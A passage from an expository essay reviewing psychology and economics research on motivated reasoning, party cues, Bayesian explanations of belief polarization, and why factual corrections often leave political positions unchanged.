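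The findings also depend on which issues researchers choose. In *Science beliefs, political ideology, and cognitive sophistication*, Pennycook, Bago and McPhetres asked two samples of Americans about 17 scientific claims that people expected to be politically divisive. Democrats and Republicans differed surprisingly little on most of them, and better reasoners were generally more likely to accept the science.

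Kahan could reply that most of these claims had never become signs of group membership. That reply doesn't work for climate change, so Pennycook and colleagues ran two experiments on it. They asked participants to be partisan when evaluating arguments about climate change. If Kahan is right, this should have widened the divide among the best reasoners, but it didn't and may have narrowed it.

### Is the bias motivated?

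Glüer and Spectre make a different objection in *Where is the Motivation in Motivated Numeracy?* (2024). They argue that even if the numeracy effect is real, Kahan's explanation of it only shows why people are motivated to reason, which is different from motivated reasoning. For example, when a table seems to show a gun ban failing, political loyalty gives a numerate Democrat a reason to do the calculation. The calculation is sound, and the Democrat accepts the correct answer because the numbers support it.

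Whether that counts as motivated reasoning depends on where reasoning begins and ends. A person who checks only unwelcome results is biased and will end up with too many welcome conclusions, even if each step is honest. Glüer and Spectre's point still matters for the remedy, because if people misread data by stopping too early, making the correct answer easier to see should help.

Gustafsson and colleagues tested this with invented data on whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms in German towns affected support for Islamic extremism. Participants read the same table twice, with help the second time. In the first experiment, with 974 British residents, a text explained how to do the calculation, which reduced the bias only slightly. In the second, the researchers added percentages to the table, and the bias fell substantially. The second reading alone can't easily explain the larger drop, since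 participants in both experiments had one. Many people apparently accept an unwelcome answer when it is easy to see.

Prior beliefs may explain some of the rest. In Kahan's experiment, the researchers estimated that a participant with average political views and numeracy was about 26 points more likely to answer correctly when the data showed that the gun ban increased crime than when they showed it reduced crime. The researchers hadn't expected this, and suggest that many people on both sides already doubted that such a ban would work. Someone with that doubt has a reason to recheck data showing that the ban worked, even if no group cares what they conclude. Stagnaro and colleagues still found a political gap after allowing for prior beliefs, so those beliefs are probably not the whole explanation.

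### When a party takes a side

Groups can also influence people more directly through what researchers call party cues, which tell people what their group thinks. Cohen (2003), in *Party Over Policy*, gave liberal and conservative students a made-up news report about a state welfare plan. The generous version paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child, with full medical insurance, food stamps and two years of college tuition. The harsh version paid $250, with partial insurance, no food stamps and a lifetime limit of 18 months. Liberals normally preferred the generous version and conservatives the harsh one.

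The report also said that 95% of one party's members in the House of Representatives supported the plan, compared with only 10% of the other party's members. The table shows the average support among the 72 students in the analysis, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Students | Own party supported the plan | Own party opposed the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 5.46 | 3.15 |
| Conservatives | 5.49 | 2.69 |

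The plan's details had no detectable effect on which side supported it. When Cohen asked the students what had shaped their opinion, they rated the details of the plan (5.71 out of 7) and their own philosophy of government (5.88) much higher than what the typical Democrat or Republican believes (3.25). In a later experiment, the party's position also changed what students assumed about a plan's factual qualities and moral meaning.

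These effects are large, but the conditions favored them. The students were strong partisans judging an unfamiliar plan, and the report gave the vote and quoted politicians arguing for and against the plan. Cohen expected party cues to matter less on issues whose moral meaning people already know, such as abortion and capital punishment.

Evidence can still persuade people when their party's leader takes the opposite view. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested this in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues* (2023), with 4,531 Americans, 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. Some participants also learned that their own party's leader, Donald Trump or Joe Biden, disagreed with the message. The leader's position often influenced people more than the message did, but the message moved them about as much as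 it did when they saw no cue. People seem to have added the two influences together, so a leader can cancel out the effect of evidence even when supporters have taken it in.

### Does feeling secure make people more open?

If people reject evidence to protect their identity, they should do so less when something else makes them feel good about themselves, which psychologists call self-affirmation. Cohen, Aronson and Steele (2000) tested this prediction on capital punishment in *When Beliefs Yield to Evidence*. They suggest that supporters may keep believing that executions deter murder partly because the belief reinforces their identity as conservatives.

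The first experiment involved 72 students with strong views on the death penalty. Some wrote about times when a quality they valued in themselves, such as a sense of humor, had made them feel good. The others listed what they had eaten and drunk in the past 48 hours. Everyone then read an invented scientific report that argued against their side. The students who had written about themselves responded more favorably to the report, on a measure that combined their beliefs about the death penalty with their opinion of the researchers. But their positions moved about as much as the other students' did, 1.74 points compared with 1.56 on a 13-point scale.

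Cohen and colleagues thought the writing task might have been too weak, so in the second experiment they used flattery. They gave 80 students a test of "social perceptiveness" and told half that they had scored in the top 5%. This time the flattered students changed their positions more, by 1.93 points on a seven-point scale compared with 1.25 among the rest. About 62% of the flattered students moved at least two points toward the report, compared with 40% of the others.

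Even students who received no praise moved more than a point toward evidence against their side. The researchers had picked students with extreme views, so some of that movement may be the drift toward milder answers that Coppock warned about. Supporters of the death penalty moved further than opponents in both experiments, as they did in Guess and Coppock's.

Later work casts doubt on self-affirmation as a remedy for political bias. In *Self-Affirmation and Identity-Driven Political Behavior* (2022), Lyons, Farhart and colleagues reported a series of studies in which separate research teams used different affirmation tasks and measured factual beliefs, policy positions, conspiracy beliefs and feelings about the other party. The teams consistently found little effect. One positive result from 80 students is weak evidence against these findings, so self-affirmation research provides little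 support for the idea that people resist political evidence to protect their self-worth.

### Do people believe what they say?

People may privately accept some of the facts they seem to reject. A Republican who tells a pollster that the economy did badly under a Democratic president may be expressing dislike of Democrats. Researchers call this expressive responding, and they test for it by paying people to be accurate. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, Bullock, Gerber and colleagues (2015) offered small payments for correct answers and for admitting "don't know", and the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers shrank sharply.

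Payment may also make people think harder, or give the answer they expect the researchers to count as correct, so a smaller gap doesn't prove that everyone had been pretending. The result is still a problem for the table experiments because, as Gustafsson and colleagues point out, participants in them probably have no strong incentive to be accurate.

In *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making*, Churchill, Gao and Rong (2026) used paid bets to measure beliefs about COVID-19. They first surveyed 100 Democrats and 100 Republicans about their experiences over the past year. In August 2024, they asked 579 other partisans to bet on how people in one of those groups had answered. More accurate estimates gave participants a better chance of winning a $10 bonus. Democrats and Republicans both estimated that about 42% had caught COVID-19, when the actual share was about 20%. The study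 had no unpaid comparison group, so we can't tell whether the money produced this agreement.

Each participant then learned the true figure for one of five questions and said whether they planned to get vaccinated. Only the other party's vaccination rate had a detectable effect on their plans. Figures on infections, medical visits, side effects and their own party's vaccination rate did not. People who had guessed the other party's rate about 26 percentage points too low were roughly 12 points more likely to plan to get vaccinated after seeing the real number, and people who had guessed too high became less likely to.

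The experiment is weaker evidence about the medical facts than it may seem. Participants were split across five questions and two parties, so only about 58 people saw each figure, and the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. When the researchers separated the parties, the result was clear only for Democrats who learned about Republicans. They mainly measured what people planned to do, not whether they got vaccinated.

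If people simply followed their group, their own party's vaccination rate should have mattered more. Churchill and colleagues can't explain why it didn't. One possibility is that people learn more from a choice they didn't expect. The students in Cohen's study also rated a welfare plan more favorably when its supporters seemed to go against their usual views, as when Republicans backed a generous plan.

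## Could resisting the evidence be reasonable?

A death penalty supporter who rates an unwelcome study as weak may be defending a view they are attached to, or may have good reason to think the study is wrong. Most experiments on motivated reasoning can't separate these explanations, because what people want to be true is usually what they already believe. A few newer experiments can, and they show that motive has a modest effect.

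### When a prior looks like a bias

Someone whose bathroom scale shows a gain of 20 kilograms overnight will suspect the scale, and nobody would call them biased for judging evidence by whether its result is plausible. Lord and colleagues accepted in 1979 that people may judge research the same way, saying they had "no real quarrel" with people who think better of studies that fit their theories (quoted in Jern, Chang and Kemp, 2014, *Belief polarization is not always irrational*). They objected to students then using their own lopsided ratings of the studies to become more certain.

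According to Jern and colleagues, researchers generally agree that lopsided ratings can be rational. They trace this point partly to a 1999 article by the political scientists Alan Gerber and Donald Green. If so, such ratings are weak evidence of a motive. The same problem affects research on attitudes to climate change. One person who dismisses a climate report may want it to be false, while another may want the truth but distrust the scientists. Both would answer a typical survey the same way, but a more trusted messenger is more likely to persuade the second.

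Researchers can call an answer biased only if they know what an unbiased person would have concluded. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, therefore stress comparing people with a model of ideal reasoning. Bayes' rule can serve as that model. Little notes in *Information Theory and Biased Beliefs* (2022) that there is only one way to apply it once we know a person's prior, the information they received, and how probable they thought that information was under each hypothesis. Experimenters rarely measure all of these. The 1979 ratings, for example, don't show how often the students expected a study of this kind to get the wrong answer.

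### Trust changes along with the belief

People also learn about their sources as they read. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that executions deter murder, and an unfamiliar research institute is about to report on the question. The reader thinks the institute is equally likely to be reliable or slanted. A reliable institute would get the answer right 90% of the time, while a slanted one would always report "no deterrence".

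The institute reports "no deterrence". To see what the reader should conclude, imagine 1,000 cases that match the reader's expectations:

- In 450 cases, executions deter murder and the institute is reliable. It reports "no deterrence" by mistake in 45 of them.
- In 50 cases, executions don't deter murder and the institute is reliable. It correctly reports "no deterrence" in 45.
- In 500 cases, the institute is slanted and always reports "no deterrence". Executions do deter murder in 450 of these.

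The report therefore appears in 590 cases. Executions deter murder in 495 of them (84%), and the institute is reliable in only 90 (15%). The reader is now slightly less sure that executions deter murder and trusts the institute much less.

The table compares this reader with one who starts 10% sure of deterrence and gives the institute the same 50% chance of being reliable. The last row shows what happens if the institute next reports that long prison sentences don't deter burglary, a question on which both readers start at 50%.

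| | Reader who starts at 90% | Reader who starts at 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that executions deter murder, after the first report | 84% | 6% |
| Trust in the institute, after the first report | 15% | 45% |
| Belief that long sentences deter burglary, after the next report | 47% | 38% |

Both readers followed Bayes' rule throughout. They had the same opinion about burglary and saw the same report, but one moved 12 points and the other only 3. An observer who didn't know about the earlier report might well mistake this difference for motivated reasoning.

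If the institute instead repeats its finding about executions, the first reader's belief falls by only another half a point, and trust drops to 8%. A third identical report would raise the belief by half a point. A reliable institute makes occasional mistakes, so a long run of the same answer increasingly suggests that the institute is slanted. It could regain trust by reporting evidence for deterrence even once, because a slanted institute would never do that.

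The example doesn't show that real readers' distrust is justified. Its result depends entirely on the starting figure of 50%, and a reader could have picked that number because they disliked the institute's politics.

### When reasonable readers move apart

Both readers became less confident that executions deter murder. Jern and colleagues show that two Bayesians with different priors about a hypothesis must still move in the same direction if they agree on how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true and if it were false.

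Two people who see the same evidence can move apart in their beliefs if they disagree about something else that affects the evidence. In one of Jern and colleagues' examples, Alice and Bob walk past an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones, and both can see that white is winning. Alice thinks Smith is playing white, so she concludes that Smith is the stronger player. Bob thinks Smith is playing black and concludes the opposite. Disagreement about how reliable a source is can have the same effect, as Henderson and Gebharter discuss in *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation*.

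Jern and colleagues built two models of the 1979 experiment on this principle. In one, Alice is 80% sure that executions deter murder but thinks there is only a 20% chance that most experts agree with her. She also assumes that when the experts are wrong, their bias makes a study equally likely to come out either way. She should therefore expect conflicting studies if she is right about deterrence, because the experts are then probably wrong, and studies that mostly agree if she is wrong, because the experts are then probably right. In the model, one study on each side raises her confidence from 80% to about 88%. Bob has the opposite views, and his belief in deterrence falls from 20% to about 12%.

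This model fits the 1979 students poorly. Lord and colleagues had picked students who thought the research supported their side, so few can have thought the experts were against them. In the other model, which avoids this problem, a study sometimes gives a badly wrong estimate of how strong deterrence is, and people dismiss whichever extreme result they find less likely. The same mixed evidence then moves Alice from 80% to about 85% and Bob from 20% to about 15%.

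Jern and colleagues claim only that the 1979 results can't rule out either model, not that the students actually had either one in mind. There may also be less polarization to explain than they assumed, since the exact replication found it only when people reported how their own views had changed.

To test whether people ever reason this way, Jern and colleagues gave 417 online participants a medical puzzle about a new patient. The patient could have one of four diseases, grouped into two classes, and a chart showed how many past patients with the same symptoms had each disease. Participants said which class the patient's disease probably belonged to, then saw two conflicting test results. In one condition, the result that supported their diagnosis pointed to a common disease and the other pointed to a rare one. A Bayesian should then dismiss the result pointing to the rare disease and become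 more certain of the original diagnosis.

Among participants who also had to say which test was more likely to be accurate, 43% became more certain in this condition, compared with 22% in a control condition where the tests named only the class of disease. When the chart gave them reason to become less certain, 63% did. However, participants who didn't have to choose between the tests most often became less certain in the first condition, the opposite of what follows from Bayes' rule. So people can respond sensibly to mixed evidence by becoming more confident, but many don't, even in a puzzle with no political content.

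### Looking harder at unwelcome evidence

Edwards and Smith found that people spend longer on arguments they disagree with and raise more objections to them. In *Disagreement, Dogmatism, and Belief Polarization* (2008), the philosopher Thomas Kelly considers whether beliefs formed this way can be justified. He contrasts this extra scrutiny with dogmatism. A dogmatist who believes that executions deter murder concludes that any evidence against this must be misleading and isn't worth reading. If two equally reliable experts disagreed, a dogmatist with no prior opinion would side with whichever spoke first.

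Someone who reads the unwelcome study closely and finds a real flaw has better grounds for resisting it, because the flaw counts against the study whatever led the reader to look for it. Kelly quotes the psychologist Thomas Gilovich, who judged the students' criticisms in the 1979 experiment "largely appropriate".

Close reading can also reveal other explanations for the evidence. Suppose a state with the death penalty has a lower murder rate than its neighbor. A supporter of the death penalty takes this as a sign of deterrence and looks no further. An opponent looks for another explanation and notices that the neighbor is much poorer. Kelly argues that how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis depends partly on which alternatives a person knows about. Both are therefore reasonable if the supporter, who hasn't thought of poverty, gives the murder rates more weight than the opponent does.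 Over many such cases, their views could move far apart.

The main objection is that this defense works only for people who don't notice what they are doing. A reader who checks only unwelcome studies will find flaws only in those. If they know this, they should suspect that the studies they liked have flaws too, and trust those less as well. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst, also a philosopher, writes that Kelly accepts this limit. But Dorst thinks that many people know they are selective, and that the drift in their views can still be rational.

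### Can a search for flaws polarize rational people?

People can often predict which way their own opinions will move. Dorst gives the example of the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who was choosing between Harvard and Oxford for graduate school in 1961. Cohen had no opinion on a technical dispute in philosophy, but he knew that Oxford students mostly took one side and Harvard students the other, so he could have guessed what he would come to believe at each school.

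Under standard Bayesian theory, rational people cannot predict which way future evidence will shift their confidence. If someone expects next year's evidence to make them more confident, on average, they should already be more confident today. In *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*, Dorst argues that most rational accounts of polarization therefore miss the main problem, which is explaining why polarization is predictable. In Jern and colleagues' models, two people may diverge after seeing a particular result, but neither can predict beforehand which way the evidence will shift their views.

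Dorst's answer depends on evidence that is hard to interpret. He imagines Haley, who has seven seconds to decide whether a string with missing letters, such as P_A_ET, can be completed to make a word. Half of these strings can be. She knows the answer if she finds "planet", but if she finds nothing, there may be no word or she may have missed it, and she can't be sure how much her failure should lower her confidence that there is one. Dorst thinks a string with a hidden word often looks a little more like a word, so it can be rational for her to stay fairly confident even though she can't say why.

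| What happens | Chance | Confidence that there is a word: standard theory | Confidence that there is a word: Dorst |
|---|---|---|---|
| There is no word | 1/2 | 33% | 33% |
| There is a word and she misses it | 1/4 | 33% | 67% |
| There is a word and she finds it | 1/4 | 100% | 100% |
| **Average** | | **50%** | **58%** |

Haley can predict that her confidence will rise on average from 50% to 58%. She still expects every puzzle to make her more accurate, because her confidence moves toward the truth in all three cases.

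Dorst thinks a search for flaws works like a search for words. A reader who finds a flaw in an unwelcome study knows how to judge it, while one who finds nothing remains unsure, so on average searching lowers the reader's opinion of the study. People also tend to be better at finding flaws in arguments against their own side, which gives those who want to learn as much as possible from their reading a reason to focus on those arguments. In Dorst's simulations, two groups started at 50% and differed only in which flaws they were good at spotting. Both always chose the search they expected to make them most accurate, and their opinions moved steadily apart.

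He also tested the word puzzle on people. A coin toss decided whether each string had a solution. Half the participants knew that heads meant there was a word, and the other half knew that tails did. After four puzzles, the first group was on average 57.7% confident that the coins had landed heads, and the second group 36.3%. Groups that saw marbles drawn from urns, which were sometimes weak evidence but easy to interpret, diverged much less. The experiment supports the claim that hard searches make people's opinions diverge, but it doesn't show that their answers were rational.

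*Contra Kevin Dorst's Rational Polarization*, an online reply, disputes the word-search argument. The standard Bayesian objection is that Haley reacts differently in two situations she supposedly can't tell apart. If she notices hints of a hidden word, she should update on them as evidence, which brings the average back to 50%. Dorst replies that people can respond to a hint without being certain they have seen one.

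Dorst may be right about that, but he concedes that someone choosing a policy for life would expect to end up more accurate by examining both sides equally. Each selective search may be reasonable, but a person who understands the drift these searches produce has a good reason to change the habit.

### Trapped priors

Some people's views don't seem to change, whatever evidence they see. One explanation, which has circulated mainly online, is that a strong prior belief can become trapped by changing how a person experiences the evidence.

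Political beliefs may resist evidence in the way a phobia does. What people perceive depends on their expectations as well as their senses, which is why white wine dyed red can taste like red wine. Someone terrified of dogs who spends an hour locked in a room with a calm Rottweiler remembers their terror rather than the dog's calm, and comes out more afraid. A strong partisan may similarly hear a sinister purpose in a harmless remark by the other party, then count the remark as further proof that the party is sinister.

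The main objection is that Bayes' rule doesn't allow contrary evidence to strengthen a belief. Suppose a reader is 90% sure of deterrence, which is odds of 9 to 1, and reads a study with a likelihood ratio of one third. The odds should fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. For belief to rise instead, the prior has to count twice. If the reader's 9 to 1 expectation also makes the study look favorable, and the reader treats that impression as new evidence, the odds become 9 × 1/3 × 9, or 27 to 1, which is 96%. A trapped prior is therefore a mistake, even if the person doesn't want to reach a particular conclusion.

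It is also unclear how often political beliefs get trapped. Neither side moved away from the evidence in Guess and Coppock's version of the 1979 experiment, even though the original looks like a clear example of trapped beliefs. The idea may describe a small number of zealots better than the average partisan.

Therapists treat a phobia of dogs gradually, starting with pictures. By analogy, a mild challenge to a zealot's beliefs might work better than an overwhelming one. This is a guess, since the phobia research didn't involve political opinions.

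### Tests that separate motive from prior belief

Researchers can separate the two explanations by measuring each person's prior belief, calculating the answer Bayes' rule recommends, and comparing it with the person's own answer. *Bayesian or biased?* (Tappin, Pennycook and Rand, 2020) did this and also used a short test of whether people stop to check an intuitive answer. People who scored higher on that test gave answers closer to the Bayesian one, and there was little sign that they were more politically biased. Most later studies of numeracy have had similar results.

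Economists have mostly tested for motivated reasoning by giving people good or bad news and checking whether they respond more to the good news. Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, lists three studies that found this pattern and five that didn't. People in these experiments generally respond too little to any news, which can hide a small effect of motivated reasoning.

Thaler avoided the problem with messages that contain no information for a Bayesian. In one question, he told participants that there were 54 murders and manslaughters per million Americans in 2008, before Barack Obama became president, and asked for the rate in 2016. They gave the median of their beliefs, the number they thought equally likely to be too high or too low. They then saw a message saying that the true answer was greater than their guess, or one saying that it was less. The message came from either True News,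 which is always right, or Fake News, which is always wrong, and participants judged how likely it was to have come from True News. Accurate answers improved their chance of winning a $10 bonus.

A participant who guesses 50 has said that the true figure is equally likely to be above or below 50. To them, "greater than 50" and "less than 50" are therefore each as likely to come from Fake News as from True News. A Bayesian should trust both messages equally, whatever they believed about crime beforehand, because each message compares the true figure with their own guess. But a Republican who wants crime to have risen under Obama will be tempted to trust "greater than 50", and a Democrat to trust "less than 50".

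Thaler ran the experiment online in June 2018 and analyzed 7,902 judgments on nine political topics, from 897 people who preferred one party to the other. On average, they thought a message that suited their party was 9.1 percentage points more likely to be true than one that didn't (standard error 0.6). The gap was clear on eight of the nine topics and wider among stronger partisans. People trusted welcome messages more, and unwelcome ones less, than messages on neutral questions such as the latitude of the center of the United States. A preregistered replication with a new sample a year later confirmed the results.

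Participants also trusted Fake News 6 points more than True News on the political questions. Their first guesses tended to be wrong in the direction their party would like, so false messages supported moving the guess further in that direction, while true ones supported moving it back.

The motive is real but fairly weak. A gap of 9 points is roughly what we would see if people treated party loyalty as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favor of each welcome message. On its own, that would move a reader from 80% confident to about 83%. The effect could still matter over years of news because it always pushes in the same direction.

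Thaler also checked whether participants had misunderstood the task by confusing the median with an average. People whose stated range was symmetrical around their guess were less likely to have made this mistake, and the result was much the same among them. Nor were people simply answering to show support for their party. Their first guess would already have shown it, but when they could guess again, they followed welcome messages more often than unwelcome ones.

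It is harder to exclude the possibility that people answer quickly at first and then think of more points in their party's favor when they see the question again, in which case their first guess would not be their true median. Participants spent the same time on welcome and unwelcome messages, just under 15 seconds, which counts against this explanation but doesn't eliminate it.

Even a perfect test of this kind detects only motives that operate during the experiment. In *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* (2019), Little models people who weigh what they want to believe against what is plausible. Wanting one conclusion also distorts the beliefs connected to it, so a voter who wants to think well of a politician may decide that the newspapers criticizing the politician are biased. The voter could then follow Bayes' rule exactly and still dismiss every critical article. An experimenter who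 recorded the voter's distrust as a prior would detect no bias, even though a motive produced the distrust.

Motive and Bayesian reasoning can therefore operate in the same person, and some theorists now combine them in one model. Rigoli (2026), in *Bayes or Pascal?*, criticizes researchers for stating theories of motivated reasoning mostly in words, and offers a computational model that extends Bayesian accounts of belief. Such a model gives experimenters more precise predictions to test, but it can't recover priors that earlier experimenters never measured. The students in 1979 read studies with real information about a question they already disagreed on. A supporter who called the unwelcome study unconvincing may have been protecting a cherished view, judging the study fairly from a different starting point, or both.

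## Why do people accept a fact and keep their position?

Researchers have repeatedly found that correcting people's factual beliefs about immigration, inequality and politicians barely changes their political positions. The people in these studies accepted the evidence, so biased judgment and distrust can't fully explain the result. Often the fact has little to do with why they hold the position, or the position rests on a moral value that doesn't depend on consequences. Moral judgments can also shape what people believe about the facts.

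### Corrected beliefs, unchanged positions

Americans overestimate how many immigrants live in their country. In one survey, their average guess was 28% of the population, when the true figure was 12%. People who guess high tend to be more hostile to immigration, so learning the true figure might make them more welcoming. Hopkins, Sides and Citrin (2019), in *The Muted Consequences of Correct Information about Immigration*, tested this in seven experiments over 11 years.

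Some participants read the true figure, some guessed first and then read it, and others never saw it. In an article for Good Authority, a political science website, Sides describes one experiment that asked for people's estimates before and after. Estimates fell by 6 points among people who only read the figure and by 11 points among those who had their guess corrected. But across the seven experiments, neither method consistently changed what people thought of immigration.

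A 2016 version of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues describes the first four experiments, in which people rated on a five-point scale whether the country should admit more or fewer legal immigrants. In 2006, people who had their guess corrected were 0.24 points more restrictive than people who only guessed. In 2008, people who read the figure were 0.29 points less restrictive. Either result alone would have looked like a real effect, but they went in opposite directions. In two experiments from 2010 combined, people who read the figure were 0.10 points more restrictive, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.04 to 0.24. If the figure made people more welcoming on average, the effect was tiny.

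Kuziemko, Norton and colleagues (2015), in *How Elastic Are Preferences for Redistribution*, gave about half of their 3,741 online participants much more information. These participants entered their household income and saw where it placed them among Americans, and what they would have earned if growth since 1980 had been shared equally. They also saw that the economy had grown faster in periods with high top tax rates, and that only the largest 0.1% of estates pay the estate tax, a federal tax on inherited wealth.

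| Answer | Without the information | Change with the information, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality is a very serious problem | 28.5% | +10.4 |
| Inequality has increased | 73.8% | +12.0 |
| Raise income tax on millionaires | 74.0% | +5.0 |
| Raise the minimum wage | 69.0% | +3.3 |
| Raise the estate tax | 17.1% | +35.7 |

Apart from the estate tax, people's views of the problem changed more than their views of what to do about it. The average tax rate they wanted for the richest 1% rose by only 0.9 percentage points, from about 30%. In the group that saw the information, 20% dropped out, compared with 9% in the other group, but those who finished were similar in both groups.

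Positions on candidates can be just as stable. Nyhan, Porter and colleagues ran two experiments during the 2016 US presidential campaign (*Taking Fact-checks Literally But Not Seriously*). In the first, participants read a news article about Donald Trump's convention speech, in which he described rising crime. Some versions added FBI figures showing that crime had fallen steeply since 1991. Trump supporters in one sample rated their belief that crime had risen at an average of 4.17 out of 5 without the figures and 3.31 with them. When the article also quoted Trump's campaign chairman rejecting the figures, the average was about 3.6, still lower than without them.

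Trump supporters' opinion of him didn't detectably change. However, five of the six estimates of the change were slightly negative, and the experiment could have missed a fall of 0.3 points on the five-point favorability scale.

The second experiment took place on the night of a presidential debate. Participants read Trump's claim that jobs were leaving Michigan and Ohio, and half also read that unemployment had fallen in both states. The correction made the beliefs of both Trump and Clinton supporters more accurate. Five days later, Trump supporters who had read it were less likely than those who hadn't to think he had won the debate, but just as likely to vote for him.

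People can also accept evidence about information campaigns without changing their position on them. Lergetporer, Pache and Zeidler (2026), in *Do People Support Information Campaigns about Inequality*, told some of their more than 3,000 respondents how often such campaigns fail to change views on redistribution. People who doubt that the campaigns work generally support them less. The evidence strongly changed respondents' beliefs about whether the campaigns work, but the researchers found no causal effect on support for them.

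### When facts do change positions

Participants in Kuziemko and colleagues' experiment greatly overestimated how many people pay the estate tax. After they saw information correcting this, support for raising the tax tripled, and the effect was almost the same a month later. A version of the information without emotional content raised support by about half, so the fact alone accounted for only part of the change.

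Facts have also moved opinion on gun control, one of the most divisive issues in American politics. In an experiment reported in *Factual knowledge can reduce attitude polarization*, researchers gave some of their 1,011 participants many credible facts from both sides and a modest incentive to learn them. These people learned the unwelcome facts as well as the welcome ones, and their positions became more moderate. The change was still present a month later.

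Even views on immigration can change. Sides mentions a study in which giving people a wider set of facts, including how well immigrants do economically and how many learn English, increased their support for immigration. Perhaps people who oppose immigration care less about the number of immigrants than about what they think immigrants do.

### The fact may matter little to the position

People may keep a position because it depends little on the corrected belief, as was apparently true of deterrence for the death penalty opponents in Guess and Coppock's experiment. But a researcher who sees only that positions didn't change can always give this explanation. To test it properly, researchers have to identify the important beliefs beforehand.

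*When Information Affects Attitudes* describes such a test. The researchers used large language models to ask people about a deeply held position and the belief most central to it. Participants then read an AI-written factual argument against that belief, an argument against a relevant belief they hadn't mentioned, or an unrelated text. Both arguments weakened the beliefs they targeted, and the effects lasted at least a week. But the argument against the central belief changed people's positions more and for longer.

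This is good evidence that relevance matters. It also suggests that experimenters who give everyone the same fact will underestimate how much facts can change people's positions, because that fact will be central for only some participants.

A person may also accept that a problem is serious but doubt the proposed solution. Kuziemko and colleagues found that learning about inequality lowered trust in government, which was already very low. In a later experiment, they deliberately lowered trust by asking people about lobbyists and the Wall Street bailout. Support fell for every antipoverty policy they asked about except the minimum wage, which doesn't require the government to hand out money.

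Others may accept that a problem exists but not see how a policy would help. When Kuziemko and colleagues described life for a family at the poverty line, participants became more concerned about poverty but hardly changed their views on policy. When the researchers also showed how much food stamps and the minimum wage provide to such a family, support rose for the minimum wage and most of the antipoverty programs.

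### Finding a new reason for the old view

When a fact undercuts someone's argument for a position, they can switch to a different argument. Rovelo, Hyde and Landgrave (2026), in *Why Does Corrective Information Have a Muted Effect on Immigration Attitudes*, call this "shifting goalposts". They gave Americans correct information about how much Mexican immigrants use welfare, and it had little effect on attitudes toward immigration. For example, a person who had complained about the cost of welfare could start complaining about jobs instead.

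People can also accept a fact and explain it in a way that suits them. Nyhan and colleagues cite earlier research on the Iraq war in which both Democrats and Republicans updated their beliefs fairly accurately as events unfolded, but interpreted those events differently. In their own experiment, they checked whether Trump supporters who accepted that crime had fallen would credit tougher policing and longer sentences, but found no sign of this. Instead, Trump supporters who read the correction thought the article was less fair and, in most comparisons, trusted federal crime statistics less, even though their beliefs had moved toward those statistics.

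It is hard to tell a new reason from an old one that a person hadn't mentioned. Suppose a supporter of the death penalty argues that executions deter murder, is convinced by a study that they don't, and then says that murderers deserve to die anyway. The supporter may have invented this reason to save their position, or it may always have been their main one. To find out, researchers need to record people's reasons, and how much each one matters to them, before presenting the evidence.

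### Moral conviction and protected values

The psychologist Linda Skitka calls a political position a moral conviction when the person holding it sees the issue as a matter of fundamental right and wrong. She measures this by asking, for instance, how far someone's position reflects their core moral beliefs. Two people can oppose the death penalty equally strongly, but if one thinks killing prisoners is wrong and the other thinks trials and appeals cost too much, only the first has a moral conviction about it.

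In *Moral Conviction* (2005), Skitka, Bauman and Sargis found that people who held a position with moral conviction wanted more distance from those who disagreed, even after controlling for how extreme, important and certain the position was. In *Opposing Torture* (2012), Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka put opponents of torture in an online discussion where everyone else seemed to support it. Those with stronger moral convictions conformed less to the majority. Both studies measured conviction instead of assigning it at random, so something else could explain the results. Resisting a majority is also different from ignoring evidence.

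Evidence about consequences may have no effect on a position that rests on a protected value, which Baron and Spranca (1997) define as a value that people refuse to trade off against others, especially money. They argue that such values come from rules about what a person must or must not do. If someone's rule is that the state must never kill a prisoner, it makes no difference to that person whether an execution prevents one murder or ten. Baron and Spranca found that people who refused trade-offs also tended to care less about quantities, to feel angry at being asked to trade, and to deny that any trade-off was necessary.

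The psychologist Philip Tetlock uses the term "sacred values" for a similar idea. In a 2000 experiment, he and his colleagues described a hospital administrator deciding whether to spend $1 million on a transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Participants thought worse of the administrator if he took a long time to decide, even when he chose to save the boy. They seemed to think he shouldn't have weighed the two at all.

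Protected values may be less absolute than people say. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Leshner asked people to think of cases where breaking their rule might be justified, and many then relaxed it. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm to their value was small or unlikely. Survey respondents who refuse to consider consequences may therefore be unable to imagine a case that would justify breaking their rule.

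A Polish brain-imaging study led by the psychologist Małgorzata Kossowska compared political positions with beliefs about ordinary facts (reported in Dolan, 2026, *Challenges to political beliefs might engage brain networks tied to self-reflection*). Inside a scanner, 43 people with strong left-wing views read eight political statements they agreed with, such as "Abortion should be legal", and eight nonpolitical ones, such as "Thomas Edison invented the light bulb". They also read five challenges to each statement. Afterward, they were less confident about the nonpolitical statements but had barely changed their minds about the political ones.

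The result largely repeats a 2016 American study of liberals. Jonas Kaplan, a neuroscientist who worked on that study, explains its result in USC Dornsife's *Which brain networks respond when someone sticks to a belief* by saying that considering another political view means imagining "an alternative version of yourself". In *Facts Won't Save Us*, Kossowska and Knorr (2026) interpret the Polish scans similarly. Challenges to political statements produced more activity in a network of brain regions linked to thinking about oneself, and people with more activity in one of these regions changed their political views less.

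The comparison can't show that people resist political facts more than other facts. According to Dolan, the researchers challenged the nonpolitical statements with factual evidence, but the political ones with moral and social arguments. Most of the political statements were also about what the law or government should do, while the nonpolitical ones were about what is true. The participants may have resisted because the subject was political, because the statements were positions rather than factual claims, or because the arguments contained little evidence. The brain activity doesn't show which explanation is right, since people may think about themselves whenever they consider a moral question, whether or not they feel threatened.

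Kossowska and Knorr also describe larger experiments, with control groups, in which people read strong arguments against their views. People at both political extremes changed their minds less than people near the center, and everyone changed more on nonpolitical issues than on political ones.

### Do reasons come after the judgment?

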